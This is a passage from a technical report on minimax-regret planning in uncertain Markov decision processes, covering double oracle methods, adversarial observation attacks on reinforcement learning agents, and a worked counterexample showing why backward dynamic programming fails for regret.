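In the one-step problem from the start of the report, action 1 earns 10 in environment A and 1 in environment B, while action 2 earns 4 and 2. If the list initially contains only A, the first step picks action 1, which has zero regret in A. The second step finds that action 1 has a regret of 1 in B, so the method adds B to the list. The policy with the lowest maximum regret over both environments takes action 1 with probability 6/7, and its maximum regret is 6/7. The search finds no environment with higher regret, so the method stops with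 the minimax-regret policy.

Each round of the method also gives bounds on the minimax regret. The first step gives a lower bound because it considers only some of nature's options. The second step gives an upper bound because it measures the maximum regret of a policy the agent could use. In the example, the bounds are 0 and 1 after the first round and meet at 6/7 after the second. A designer who runs out of time can stop early and still know the current policy's maximum regret.

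These guarantees depend on solving the second step exactly, and that step takes the most computation. It requires finding the rewards and the best policy for those rewards together, and Regan and Boutilier's formulation needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. They found that the method needed few rounds, but solution time grew so fast that exact answers were feasible only for small MDPs. Engelen and colleagues' hardness results for certifying a single policy's regret suggest that no general method can avoid this kind of growth in solution time.

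Regan and Boutilier therefore also tried letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The resulting reward function is still allowed, so the policy's regret under it is a lower bound on maximum regret. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10% on random MDPs small enough to solve exactly. The faster version took less than three seconds per computation on a problem with 90 states and ten actions. But the method no longer gives an upper bound, and it may stop before it reaches the best policy.

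### Double oracle

The first step of constraint generation considers all policies at once, which a linear program can do for a small MDP but not for neural network policies. Double oracle methods instead keep two growing lists, one of policies and one of cases. In the three-state example, the policy list might contain the best policy and its opposite, and the case list might contain the true case and the attack that swaps which policy does well. An agent that picks one of the two policies at random before it starts gets 50 on average in both cases, so it no longer has to keep switching between them. The method then looks for a new attack that does well against this mixture.

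Xu and colleagues built a version called MIRROR for planning patrols against poachers, based on data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The rangers divide limited effort among areas of one square kilometre, and they don't know how attractive each area is to poachers. Patrols also deter later poaching, so the rangers need a plan over several months rather than a single best allocation. The reward is the amount of wildlife at the end. Each round of MIRROR has four steps:

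1. Make a table of the regret of every listed policy in every listed environment, and compute the best random mixture for each side.
2. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against nature's current mixture of environments.
3. Search for an environment in which the agent's current mixture of policies has the most regret.
4. Add what the two searches found to the lists, and repeat until neither side can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

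Training the new policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The best possible value in each environment doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so the policy with the highest average return on nature's mixture of environments also has the lowest average regret. Nature's search is harder because it has to find both an environment and a policy that does very well there, to serve as the comparator.

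MIRROR adjusts the environment and the alternative policy by gradient steps that increase the difference between the alternative policy's return and the agent's, because training a new policy for every small change of environment would take too long. It may update either one alone or both. The alternative policy may therefore not be the best one for the final environment, in which case the search underestimates regret.

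Xu and colleagues prove that if both searches are exact, MIRROR stops after finitely many rounds with a mixture whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Searches that use reinforcement learning aren't exact, and the researchers sometimes found that a policy trained for one environment performed worse there than a policy trained for another. To compensate, they trained extra policies on slightly altered environments and added them to the table, which gave each environment more candidates for its best policy. They also stopped after at most ten rounds to save time.

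Inexact searches also make the stopping rule less reliable. When both searches are exact, minimax regret is at least the new policy's average regret against nature's mixture and at most the agent's largest regret in any environment. The lower bound is too high if training misses the best new policy, and the upper bound is too low if nature's search misses the worst environment. Both errors make the gap between the bounds look smaller than it is, so the method can stop before it has converged.

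In the tests, MIRROR had a lower maximum regret than every alternative, including a maximin method, across different park sizes, planning horizons and levels of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues computed these figures using only the policies and environments in their table, so the figures are also lower bounds on the true maximum regret. MIRROR chooses its mixture from such a table too, which may have helped it. Still, all the methods were evaluated on the same table, and MIRROR's advantage grew with the planning horizon.

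### Training an adversary

To find the worst observation attack on a policy, the designer can train a second agent as the adversary. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 by using reinforcement learning to solve the adversary's MDP. Given enough training, this could find the strongest attack. But in a video game, each of the adversary's actions is an entire image, so the space of actions to search is enormous.

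PA-AD, the method introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), splits the job between a "director" that learns which action to trick the agent into taking and an "actor" that looks for a small change to the picture that makes the agent take it. In an Atari game, the director has at most 18 actions to choose from. For policies that choose actions at random or from a continuous range, the director specifies a direction in which to push the agent's behaviour. Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director produces the strongest possible attack, provided the actor does its part exactly. Unlike the direct method, PA-AD needs access to the agent's neural network.

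The quality of the search makes a huge difference to the answer. Sun and colleagues attacked an ordinary agent on *Ant*, a simulated four-legged robot, with the same limit on the size of the distortion each time:

| Attack | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 426 |
| Largest change in action at each step | 1,759 | 3,928 |
| Lowest estimated value at each step | 268 | 5,419 |
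| Adversary trained directly | −872 | 6,559 |
| PA-AD | −2,580 | 8,267 |

If the comparator is the agent's own unattacked score, every loss in the last column is an estimated lower bound on the same maximum regret. The agent looks quite robust under random noise, but PA-AD finds a loss nearly 20 times as large. A trained adversary can accept a small loss now to steer the agent into a trap later, which attacks that treat each step separately can't plan to do.

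A trained adversary can also fail to learn. With the same number of training steps, the directly trained adversary lowered the score of an agent that scored 21 at *Pong* by one point, while PA-AD lowered it by 42, the largest loss the game allows. PA-AD isn't always stronger, though. On *HalfCheetah*, another simulated robot, it lowered an ordinary agent's score to −356, while the directly trained adversary lowered it to −660. It is therefore safer to run several attacks and use the largest loss.

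One way to get an upper bound is to give the adversary more freedom than it really has, if that makes its worst case easier to compute. Another is to prove that no permitted distortion would change the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues proved this for every frame their robust *Pong* agent met in testing, which guarantees its score in those games against any attack within the limit. For their *RoadRunner* agent, they could prove it for only 47.5% of actions, and they considered guaranteed scores infeasible for most tasks.

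### Defences fitted to one adversary

A policy trained against only one kind of adversary may learn to resist that kind and remain weak against others. Belaire and colleagues support this claim by comparing PA-ATLA-PPO, which Sun and colleagues trained in alternation with a PA-AD adversary, to their own RAD-PPO, which trains without attacks. On *Hopper*, PA-ATLA-PPO's score fell from 3,449 without interference to 1,564 under random noise, while RAD-PPO's fell only from 3,473 to 3,415. On *HalfCheetah*, PA-ATLA-PPO's score fell from 6,289 to 3,414, and RAD-PPO's from 4,426 to 4,387.

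However, Sun and colleagues reported very different results for PA-ATLA-PPO under random noise:

| Task | Unperturbed score, both papers | Random noise, Belaire and colleagues | Random noise, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hopper* | 3,449 | 1,564 (limit 0.15) | 3,325 (limit 0.075) |
| *HalfCheetah* | 6,289 | 3,414 (limit 0.15) | 6,215 (limit 0.15) |

On *Hopper*, Belaire and colleagues allowed twice as much distortion, which may explain the difference. The limits were equal on *HalfCheetah*, yet one paper reports a loss of 2,875 points and the other a loss of 74. The tests may have differed in how they generated the noise or in some other part of the set-up. Until somebody resolves the conflict, this comparison is weak evidence that PA-ATLA-PPO had overfitted to its adversary.

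Sun and colleagues' results are better evidence. ATLA-PPO, an earlier defence, was trained against the direct kind of adversary. On *Ant* it scored 3,765 against a new adversary of that kind but only 220 against PA-AD. Part of this difference may be because PA-AD is the stronger attack on *Ant*, since it was also stronger against the ordinary agent.

*Hopper* provides a cleaner case. PA-AD was the stronger attack on an ordinary agent there, reducing its score to 160, compared with 636 for the directly trained adversary. But the directly trained adversary was stronger against PA-ATLA-PPO, which had trained with PA-AD. It reduced that agent's score to 1,529, compared with 2,521 for PA-AD. We would expect this result if the agent had overfitted to PA-AD, although PA-AD remained the stronger attack on PA-ATLA-PPO in the other three tasks. A designer who tested the *Hopper* agent only against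 PA-AD would have estimated its loss at 928 points, less than half of the 1,920 it lost against the directly trained adversary.

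## Why a minimax-regret plan cannot be built backward from its last step

Constraint generation and double oracle methods compare whole policies and solve a new planning problem in every round. Value iteration needs much less computation because it solves the later steps first, stores one number for each state, and uses those numbers to solve the earlier steps. Belaire and colleagues consider this approach theoretically invalid for minimax regret because the objective lacks optimal substructure.

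### What backward planning needs

Let $F(s,\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, where lower is better. Let $\langle a,\rho\rangle$ be the policy that takes action $a$ first and then follows the continuation $\rho$. The score has optimal substructure if, for every first action $a$ and every continuation $\rho$,

$$F(s,\langle a,\rho^{*}\rangle)\le F(s,\langle a,\rho\rangle),$$

where $\rho^{*}$ is any continuation with the lowest possible score from every state that could come next. In other words, the planner can attach a best ending to any beginning without regretting it later.

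Expected cost has this property. If action $a$ costs $c(s,a)$, then

$$F(s,\langle a,\rho\rangle)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,F(s',\rho).$$

The continuation affects the total only through its expected costs, and the weights on those costs are never negative, so lowering the costs can't raise the total. The planner can therefore store the lowest expected cost from each state and discard every other continuation.

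### A route with two decisions

Suppose a driver can take road E straight to the destination, or take a free road to a junction and then either road C or road D to the destination. Road E costs 1 or 100, road C costs 0 or 10, and road D always costs 8. The costs of E and C vary independently, and the driver learns nothing about them on the way. The driver's regret is the cost of the chosen route minus the cost of the cheapest route in the same case.

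When the junction is considered on its own, a driver who takes D pays 8 too much if C costs 0. If C costs 10, D is the cheapest road and a driver who takes C pays 2 too much. The maximum regret is therefore 2 for C and 8 for D, so C is the better choice.

From the start, there are four cases and three routes:

| Cost of E | Cost of C | Cheapest route costs | Regret of E | Regret of C | Regret of D |
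|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 2 | 0 |
| **Maximum regret** | | | **100** | **9** | **8** |

Now D is the best choice, with a maximum regret of 8. A backward planner would already have stored C at the junction and discarded D, so it would end up with a maximum regret of 9. It would also have stored the wrong maximum regret for C, which is 2 from the junction but 9 from the start, even though the road between them is free.

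The loss can be larger. Suppose C could cost 15 instead of 10, and E could cost 0 instead of 1. From the junction, C would still be better, with a maximum regret of 7 against 8 for D. But from the start, C would have a maximum regret of 15, while D would still have 8.

Randomising doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the driver takes C with probability $p$ at the junction and D otherwise. From the junction, the regret is $8(1-p)$ if C costs 0 and $2p$ if it costs 10, so the best choice is $p=0.8$, with a maximum regret of 1.6. From the start, the regrets in the two worst cases are $8(1-p)$ and $7+2p$. These are equal at $p=0.1$, where the maximum regret is 7.2, and giving E any probability would raise it. A driver who used $p=0.8$, the best choice from the junction, would have a maximum regret of 8.6 from the start.

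### How road E affects the choice at the junction

The driver can no longer take road E at the junction, but E still affects the comparator. When E costs 1 and C costs 10, the cheapest route costs 8 from the junction but 1 from the start, so the driver has already incurred a regret of 7 by not taking E.

For any policy that goes to the junction, regret from the start in case $u$ is

$$\mathrm{reg}_{\text{start}}(\pi,u)=g(u)+\mathrm{reg}_{\text{junction}}(\pi,u),$$

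where $g(u)$ is the lowest cost from the junction minus the lowest cost from the start. Here $g(u)$ is 7 when E costs 1 and C costs 10, and zero in the other three cases. If it were the same in every case, it would raise every policy's maximum regret equally and C would remain the better choice. But it raises regret only in the case where C does badly, so it changes which road is best.

The sum is correct for each case separately, and Rigter and colleagues turn the same idea into a general recursion for regret. The sum can go wrong when the planner takes a maximum at the junction before adding $g(u)$, because this discards which case produced the maximum. For D, the largest regret at the junction is 8, which requires C to cost 0, and the largest value of $g(u)$ is 7, which requires C to cost 10. Adding them gives 15, but they can't occur together, and D's true maximum regret is 8.

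Regan and Boutilier avoided splitting minimax regret into stages when rewards are uncertain, because an adversary that can set the rewards separately at each stage has too much power. Their constraint generation method instead uses one reward function for the whole problem.

A backward planner could avoid the mistake by storing the cost of each continuation in every case. In the example, C costs 0 or 10 and D costs 8 or 8. C has the lower cost in the first case and D in the second, so the planner would have to keep both. It could safely discard a third road that always cost 11, because C costs less in every case. But this pruning may not remove much. With ten junctions in a row and two roads at each, up to 1,024 continuations could survive, and the list of cases could also be very long.

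The example still works if each cost can take any value between its limits, since a route's regret is largest when its own roads have their highest costs and all other roads have their lowest. It is then an instance of the robust shortest path problem, which *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) defines as finding the path with the smallest maximum regret when each road's cost lies between a lower and an upper limit. This problem is NP-hard, but *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) describes a simple approximation. The planner sets every cost to the midpoint of its range and finds the ordinary shortest path, which it can do by working backward. The resulting path has at most twice the smallest possible maximum regret. In the example, the midpoints are 50.5 for E and 5 for C, so the method picks C and gets a maximum regret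 of 9 instead of 8.

Building the plan forward, one step at a time, doesn't solve the problem either. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) notes that always taking the action with the smallest maximum "myopic" regret isn't enough in general.

### Forgone options and changes of mind

Decision theorists have studied the same difficulty as a question about consistent choice. They measure regret against a set of options called the menu. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) distinguishes this menu from the options still available. At the junction, only C and D are available, but the menu may also include E, which is now a forgone opportunity.

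They illustrate the difference with a student who has an exam in two days. The exam may be easy or hard, and the student can study on both days, play on the first day and study on the second, or play on both. Studying on both days brings a large benefit if the exam is hard, and never studying brings a penalty. These payoffs satisfy their conditions:

| Plan | Payoff if easy | Payoff if hard | Maximum regret, all three plans in the menu | Maximum regret on day two, first plan removed |
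|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 5 | 4 | Unavailable |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day, the plan to play and then study has the lowest maximum regret, so the student plays. On the second day, if the student compares only the two remaining plans, playing has the lower maximum regret, so the student plays again despite having learned nothing new about the exam. Decision theorists call this a preference reversal, a form of dynamic inconsistency. If the student still includes the forgone plan when calculating regret, studying has a maximum regret of 3 and playing has 4, so the student studies as planned.

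Halpern and Leung prove that this always works when the agent learns nothing new and the menu stays the same. Each plan's regret then stays the same too, so a plan that was best among all the original options is still best among those that remain. In the road example, a driver who keeps E in the menu compares a regret of 9 for C with 8 for D at the junction and takes D.

Removing forgone options has a philosophical defence, called consequentialism in this literature. On this view, it is irrational to care about options that are gone, so an agent should make the same choice whenever it faces the same remaining decisions. Value iteration also works this way, since it stores one answer for each state regardless of what was available earlier. But Halpern and Leung give two decision trees with an identical later part where the best plans from the start require different choices. No rule based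 only on the remaining decisions can be right in both trees. The junction is another example, because C would also be the right choice from the start if E had never existed.

Consequentialism seems to be the wrong requirement for a policy that is trained before it is used, because the designer wants to limit regret measured from the start. The preference reversal makes such a policy harder to compute but no harder to carry out, since the finished policy can take D at the junction without reconsidering.

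Another response is for the agent to predict its own changes of mind, which decision theorists call sophistication. A sophisticated driver who will ignore E at the junction knows they would take C there, so they don't count D as achievable. They compare a maximum regret of 100 for E with 9 for C, go to the junction and take C. This plan is consistent, but it is the one the backward planner found, and its maximum regret is 1 higher than necessary.

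Keeping forgone options in the menu gives the right answer in the example, but ordinary value iteration still doesn't work, because the planner can't find the best choice at the junction without knowing what was available at the start. In a larger MDP, the planner would have to measure regret against every policy the agent could have followed from the start, in each possible environment.

Consistency is harder to achieve when the agent learns as it goes. Halpern and Leung show that keeping forgone options is then necessary but not sufficient to rule out preference reversals in general. The agent's set of beliefs must also meet a condition related to rectangularity, which roughly requires that the agent can combine any belief about what it will learn with any belief about what will follow. Their result doesn't carry over directly to uncertain MDPs, because they measure regret against the best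 outcome in each fully specified state of the world, including the results of chance. The usual comparator in an uncertain MDP is the best policy for an agent that knows the environment's probabilities but not how each random event will turn out.

### Worst-case value under rectangular uncertainty

Maximin does not have the problem with road E because it has no comparator. At the junction, the highest possible cost is 10 for C and 8 for D, so the driver chooses D and records 8 as the junction's worst-case cost. At the start, E could cost 100, so going to the junction and taking D is still best.

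For an MDP with uncertain transition probabilities, the corresponding recursion is the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{d}\ \min_{T_s\in U_s}\ \sum_a d(a)\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_s(s'\mid a)\,V(s')\right]$$

Here $d$ gives a probability for each action in state $s$, and $U_s$ is the set of possible transition probabilities out of that state. Each update finds the action probabilities with the best worst-case result. Repeated sweeps converge as they do in ordinary value iteration.

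The equation lets nature choose the transition probabilities separately in each state, so it describes the original problem only if the probabilities in one state don't constrain those in another. Rectangular uncertainty guarantees this, because the unknown parameters of each state-action pair vary independently of all others. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows links between actions in the same state but not between states.

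An example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this independence. An agent has an equal chance of starting in either of two rooms, and it acts only once. In the first room, its best action earns $1-p$ on average, where $p$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. In the second room, it can accept a bet worth $2p-1$ on average or decline it and get 0.

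If the agent considers the second room alone, it should decline, because the bet could be worth −1. But if $p$ is the same in both rooms, the bet pays well exactly when the first room pays badly. An agent that always declines has an average reward of $(1-p)/2$, which could be 0. If it accepts the bet half the time, its average reward is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. Planning for each room separately misses this guaranteed gain. If $p$ could take different values in the two rooms, accepting the bet half the time could lose 1/4 on average, and declining would be correct.

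When the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, closed, bounded and convex, Grand-Clément proves that solving the robust Bellman equation gives the best worst-case value. A single memoryless policy can achieve this value from every starting state. The policy may need to randomise unless the parameters of each state-action pair are independent.

Convexity means that if two environments are possible, every mixture of their transition probabilities is possible too. The finite lists of environments that some planners use lack this property. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, only one of which ever leads to a reward, and it doesn't know which. In Grand-Clément's version with a discount factor of 0.99, a memoryless policy can guarantee a return of only about 24.9, by choosing at random every time. An agent with memory can learn from its first try which door is right and guarantee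 about 49.3. The robust Bellman equation gives 24.9, which would be correct only if intermediate probabilities were also possible, including one that made both doors equally good.

Rectangularity is also close to the weakest assumption that works. For closed, bounded and convex uncertainty sets, Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors exactly when the set is s-rectangular. Without s-rectangularity, the equation may still give the right value in particular problems. If the designer assumes the parameters are independent when they are linked, the guarantee is still valid but may be too low, as it was for the two rooms.

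Rectangularity isn't enough to make backward planning work for regret, though. In the road example, the costs of E and C are already independent, and backward planning still fails. A policy's worst-case value depends on how that policy performs in each possible environment, whereas its regret also depends on how well the alternatives would have performed in the same environment. Engelen and colleagues prove that minimising maximum regret remains computationally hard under rectangular uncertainty.

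### False observations break the property for value too

Optimal substructure can fail under observation attacks even without a comparator. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the agent earns a reward for action 2 in state 1 and for action 1 in states 2 and 3.

Suppose a planner works out the best response to the adversary separately in each state. For states 2 and 3, it stores the instruction "take action 1 whatever you see", which has a value of 100. For state 1, it stores "take action 2 whatever you see", which earns 1 and leads to state 2, so it also has a value of 100. But the agent doesn't know its true state, so it can't tell which instruction to follow. If it follows the instruction for state 1 everywhere, it gets only about 33, and no other memoryless policy gets 100 from all three states either.

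Ordinary value iteration assumes the agent can choose its action in one state without affecting its choice in another. Here, the agent chooses an action for each observation, and the adversary can show it the same observation in several states. The agent's choices in those states are therefore linked, much as nature's choices are linked when uncertainty isn't rectangular.

Memory can help. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can take action 2 once and then action 1 forever, earning 100 without using any observations. But the planner then has to choose an action for each history, or for each set of states the agent might be in, and there can be far more of these than states.

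Replacing regret with maximin would not make ordinary value iteration valid in the setting that Belaire and colleagues study. Regret adds a further difficulty there because it is measured against the policy's own value without an attack. Suppose that partway through a task, a false observation sends the agent into room P instead of room Q. One continuation always presses button 1, which earns 10 in Q and nothing in P, and another always presses button 2, which earns 5 in either room. Both ignore what the agent sees, so both have zero regret when measured from either room. Measured from the start, however, the first has a regret of 10, because the agent would have reached Q without the attack, while the second has a regret of 0. A planner that stored only the regret from each room would have no reason to prefer the second.

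## Dynamic programming on regret and where it errs

For any one set of road costs, the driver's regret from the start was the regret of going to the junction plus the regret of the road taken from there. Rigter and colleagues proved that regret can be written as such a sum in every MDP with a goal to reach, and they built a planning algorithm on this result. The algorithm produces an upper bound on maximum regret, and a modified version did well in tests. They also claimed that the algorithm was exact under rectangular uncertainty, which would have made backward planning valid for minimax regret, but this claim was wrong.

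### The regret Bellman equation

In their problems the agent pays costs, without discounting, until it reaches a goal state. Take a single known environment, and let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$. The regret of a policy from $s$ is $V^{\pi}(s)-V^*(s)$. Its first term is the expected cost of the next action plus the policy's expected cost from the state that follows. Adding and subtracting the best cost from that next state gives

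$$\mathrm{reg}(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left[g(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{reg}(s',\pi)\right],$$

$$g(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

The gap $g(s,a)$ is the return lost by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally, instead of acting optimally from the start. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other.

In the sum of the gaps along a run, the best cost $V^*$ from each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The sum is therefore the total cost of the run, minus $V^*$ at the start, plus $V^*$ at the end. The last term is zero if the run ends at a goal, so the proof requires a policy that reaches a goal with probability 1.

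In the earlier road example, driving to the junction instead of taking road E has a gap of 7, so it adds 7 to the regret. Taking C has a gap of 2, which adds 2 more.

With one known environment, the equation offers no advantage over ordinary planning, because the policy with the least regret also has the lowest cost. It is more interesting with several possible environments, because it expresses regret as a sum of step-by-step costs, the form that value iteration requires.

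### Letting nature choose again at every step

The algorithm takes a finite list of environments. It first solves each environment $u$ separately by ordinary value iteration, which gives the best costs $V^*_u$ and therefore the gaps $g_u(s,a)$. It then sets a regret score $R(s)$ to zero in every state and repeatedly updates the scores:

$$R(s)=\min_a\max_u\left[g_u(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T_u(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s')\right]$$

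For each action, the planner finds the environment that maximises the gap plus the later score, then takes the action with the smallest worst case. A tiny penalty per step guarantees that the updates converge.

This is the robust Bellman equation with gaps in place of costs, so nature can again pick a different environment at every step.

Rigter and colleagues argued that this freedom gives nature no advantage under rectangular uncertainty. Suppose nature uses the costs and transition probabilities of one environment at the start and those of another at the junction. If the parameters of each state-action pair vary independently, a third environment on the list has exactly that combination, so nature could have picked it at the start and kept it. The argument is correct for ordinary costs, which is why backward planning works for maximin. They concluded that it also held for regret, and described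 the resulting algorithm as the first scalable exact one for uncertain MDPs in which both costs and transitions are unknown.

### A counterexample with independent costs

A small calculation, which isn't taken from their paper, is enough to test the claim. A driver can take a safe road that always costs 8, or a free road to a junction. From the junction, road C costs 0 or 15 and road D costs 10 or 15, independently of each other. There are four environments:

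| Cost of C | Cost of D | Best cost from start | Best cost from junction | Gap of free road | Gap of C at junction | Regret of free road, then C | Regret of safe road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 15 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Largest** | | | | **7** | **5** | **7** | **8** |

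In every row, the regret of the route through C is the sum of its two gaps, as the regret Bellman equation requires. The maximum regret is 7 for the route through C, 8 for the safe road, and 15 for going to the junction and taking D. Among these three plans, the driver should take the route through C.

The algorithm starts from the junction. C has a maximum regret of 5 there and D has 15, so the algorithm stores C with a score of 5. At the start, the free road's largest gap is 7. Adding the stored 5 gives the junction route a score of 12, so the algorithm picks the safe road, which has a score of 8.

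The two numbers the algorithm adds can't occur together, because they require D to have different costs. The free road has a gap of 7 only if D costs 15, because then the junction has no good road left. C has a gap of 5 only if D costs 10, because then the driver should have taken D.

Rectangularity doesn't prevent this, because it lets nature combine parameters from different state-action pairs, and here nature has used the same parameter twice. The free road's ordinary cost is zero in all four environments, so with ordinary costs nature would have nothing to choose at the start. But the road's gap includes the best cost from the junction, which depends on D. An action's gap can depend on every parameter that matters later in the trip, so the gaps aren't independent even when the costs are.

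Randomising doesn't fix the algorithm either. A driver who takes the safe road with probability 7/15 and otherwise goes to the junction and takes C has a maximum regret of 56/15, or about 3.73, the lowest possible. If the algorithm may randomise at each state, it mixes C and D at the junction in proportions 3 to 1, because that is the best mixture when the safe road is ignored. It then sends the driver to the junction with probability 8/15. The resulting policy has a higher maximum regret, 86/15 or about 5.73, because the driver sometimes takes D at a cost of 15 when C has a cost of 0.

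### How far off the choice can be

In the first example, picking the safe road raises the maximum regret only from 7 to 8. The increase can be much larger on a longer route, because the algorithm can repeat the mistake at every step.

Suppose a driver can take the safe road, which costs 13, or a free road through twelve junctions. At each junction, the driver can leave by a side road that costs 14 or 15, or continue. The road after the last junction costs 0 or 15. All thirteen unknown costs are independent. Continuing through every junction has a maximum regret of 2, because the driver might pay 15 when the safe road costs 13. Taking the safe road has a maximum regret of 13, because the other route might be free.

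At each junction, the gap for continuing can be 1 if that junction's side road costs 14 and everything further on costs 15. The algorithm counts this gap at all twelve junctions, then adds a gap of 2 for starting out on the free road, which requires every side road to cost 15. No two of these gaps can occur together, but the algorithm adds them all and gives the through route a score of 14. It therefore takes the safe road, whose maximum regret is more than six times the lowest achievable.

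### The correction

Rigter and colleagues found the error after publication. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter withdrew the exactness claim and explained the error in general terms. When the algorithm computes the gap at one step, it uses the best cost from the next state under the environment chosen for the current step. Under independence, it should use the environment that nature will apply from the next state onward. In the example, D would then have the same cost in both gaps.

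Correcting the formula doesn't give an efficient algorithm, because the gap at the start would then depend on the environment that nature uses at the junction. The planner would again have to store each continuation's result in every environment.

The correction is easy to miss. Rigter and colleagues added it to the full version of their paper in February 2023, but the abstract still describes the method as exact for independent uncertainties. A December 2025 copy of Oxford's repository record of the paper has the same abstract and includes no correction.

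The NP-hardness result of Engelen and colleagues for rectangular uncertainty, from August 2026, makes a fast exact method very unlikely, but it doesn't refute the original claim on its own. It concerns problems with a compact description, such as a range for each unknown probability, whereas the algorithm takes a list of complete environments. Under independence, that list can be exponentially longer than the description. The thirteen two-valued costs above give 8,192 environments, and forty would give more than a trillion. An algorithm could therefore be exact and take a reasonable time per listed environment, yet be far too slow on the compact problem. The small counterexample does refute the claim, because it has only four environments, all of them listed, and the algorithm still picks the wrong road.

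### An upper bound on maximum regret

Let $\mathrm{MR}_1(\pi)$ be the maximum regret of policy $\pi$ when nature may choose the environment again at every step. Nature can still keep the same environment throughout, so $\mathrm{MR}_1(\pi)\ge\mathrm{MR}(\pi)$, whether or not the uncertainty is rectangular. In the first example, the route through C has $\mathrm{MR}_1=12$ and $\mathrm{MR}=7$.

Most of the searches for bad cases described earlier gave lower bounds, so an upper bound is a useful complement, although it covers only the environments on the list. If the list is short, the planner can compute a finished policy's exact maximum regret over it by evaluating the policy in each environment. The bound therefore matters mainly as the quantity the algorithm minimises when it chooses a policy, and a loose bound can lead to a poor choice.

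Rigter and colleagues proved a limit on how loose it can be. If the policy needs at most $H$ steps on average to reach a goal, whatever nature does, then

$$0\le\mathrm{MR}_1(\pi)-\mathrm{MR}(\pi)\le\left(\delta_C+2\delta_{V^*}+2\delta_T\,C_{\max}H\right)H.$$

The three $\delta$ terms measure how much the environments differ. Between any two environments, the expected cost of an action differs by at most $\delta_C$, and the best cost from a state differs by at most $\delta_{V^*}$. Turning one environment's transition probabilities into the other's requires moving at most $\delta_T$ of the total probability. $C_{\max}$ is the highest expected cost of any action.

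The bound goes to zero as the environments become identical, but its numerical value is rarely informative. For the route through C, $\delta_C$ and $\delta_{V^*}$ are both 15, $\delta_T$ is zero and $H$ is 2, so the bound is 90, while the actual error is 5. The transition term also grows with the square of the number of steps. If actions cost at most 1, the agent needs 20 steps, and environments differ by a shift of only 5% of the transition probability, that term alone adds 40 to the bound, even though the policy's total expected cost is at most 20.

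### Options that last several steps

Nature has too much power because it can switch environments at every step, so Rigter and colleagues make it switch less often. They replace single actions with options, an established technique in reinforcement learning. An $n$-step option is a policy that the agent follows for $n$ steps or until it reaches a goal, whichever comes first. The agent picks an option, nature picks one environment for the option's whole duration, and the process repeats from the state where the agent ends up.

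The recursion keeps its form, with options in place of actions. The gap of an option is its expected cost over the $n$ steps, plus the best cost from the state where it ends, minus the best cost from the state where it begins. The best costs at the intermediate states cancel within a single environment, so nature can no longer manipulate them.

Two-step options solve the first road example. One option covers the whole trip, so Nature must choose a single cost for D. The route through C then gets its true score of 7, and the algorithm picks it.

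On the route with twelve junctions, longer options lower the score gradually:

| Steps per option | Score of the through route | Score of the safe road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13 | Safe road |
| 2 | 8 | 13 | Through route |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | Through route |
| 4 | 5 | 13 | Through route |
| 13 | 2 | 13 | Through route |

The score reaches the true maximum regret only when a single option covers all thirteen steps, but two-step options are enough to choose the right policy, because the choice depends only on how the score ranks the policies.

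Rigter and colleagues proved that the score is an upper bound on the policy's true maximum regret for every $n$, and that multiplying $n$ by a whole number never raises the best achievable score. Going from one step to two or three therefore cannot raise it, but the proof doesn't cover going from two to three. The policy's true maximum regret could also rise even as the score falls.

The program also searches a narrower set of options than the theorem covers. When the uncertain parameters are linked, the best option may need to depend on everything that has happened since it began, and the proof allows for this. To keep the computation manageable, the program searches only options that depend on the current state and the number of steps taken. The guarantee still holds when moving up from one-step options, which have no history to depend on. But a restricted four-step option can't always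 reproduce two two-step options in a row, because the second two-step option can depend on the state in which it began, and the four-step option keeps no record of that state.

### The price of longer options

With options, each update of a state's score requires solving a planning problem. The planner must find the $n$-step policy with the smallest worst-case total over the listed environments, which is a small minimax-regret problem with linked uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues write it as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables indicate whether the option takes a given action in a given state at a given step.

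If each state can lead to $k$ others, an option can visit up to about $k^n$ states. The size of the program grows in proportion to

$$|A|\cdot|U|\cdot n\,k^n,$$

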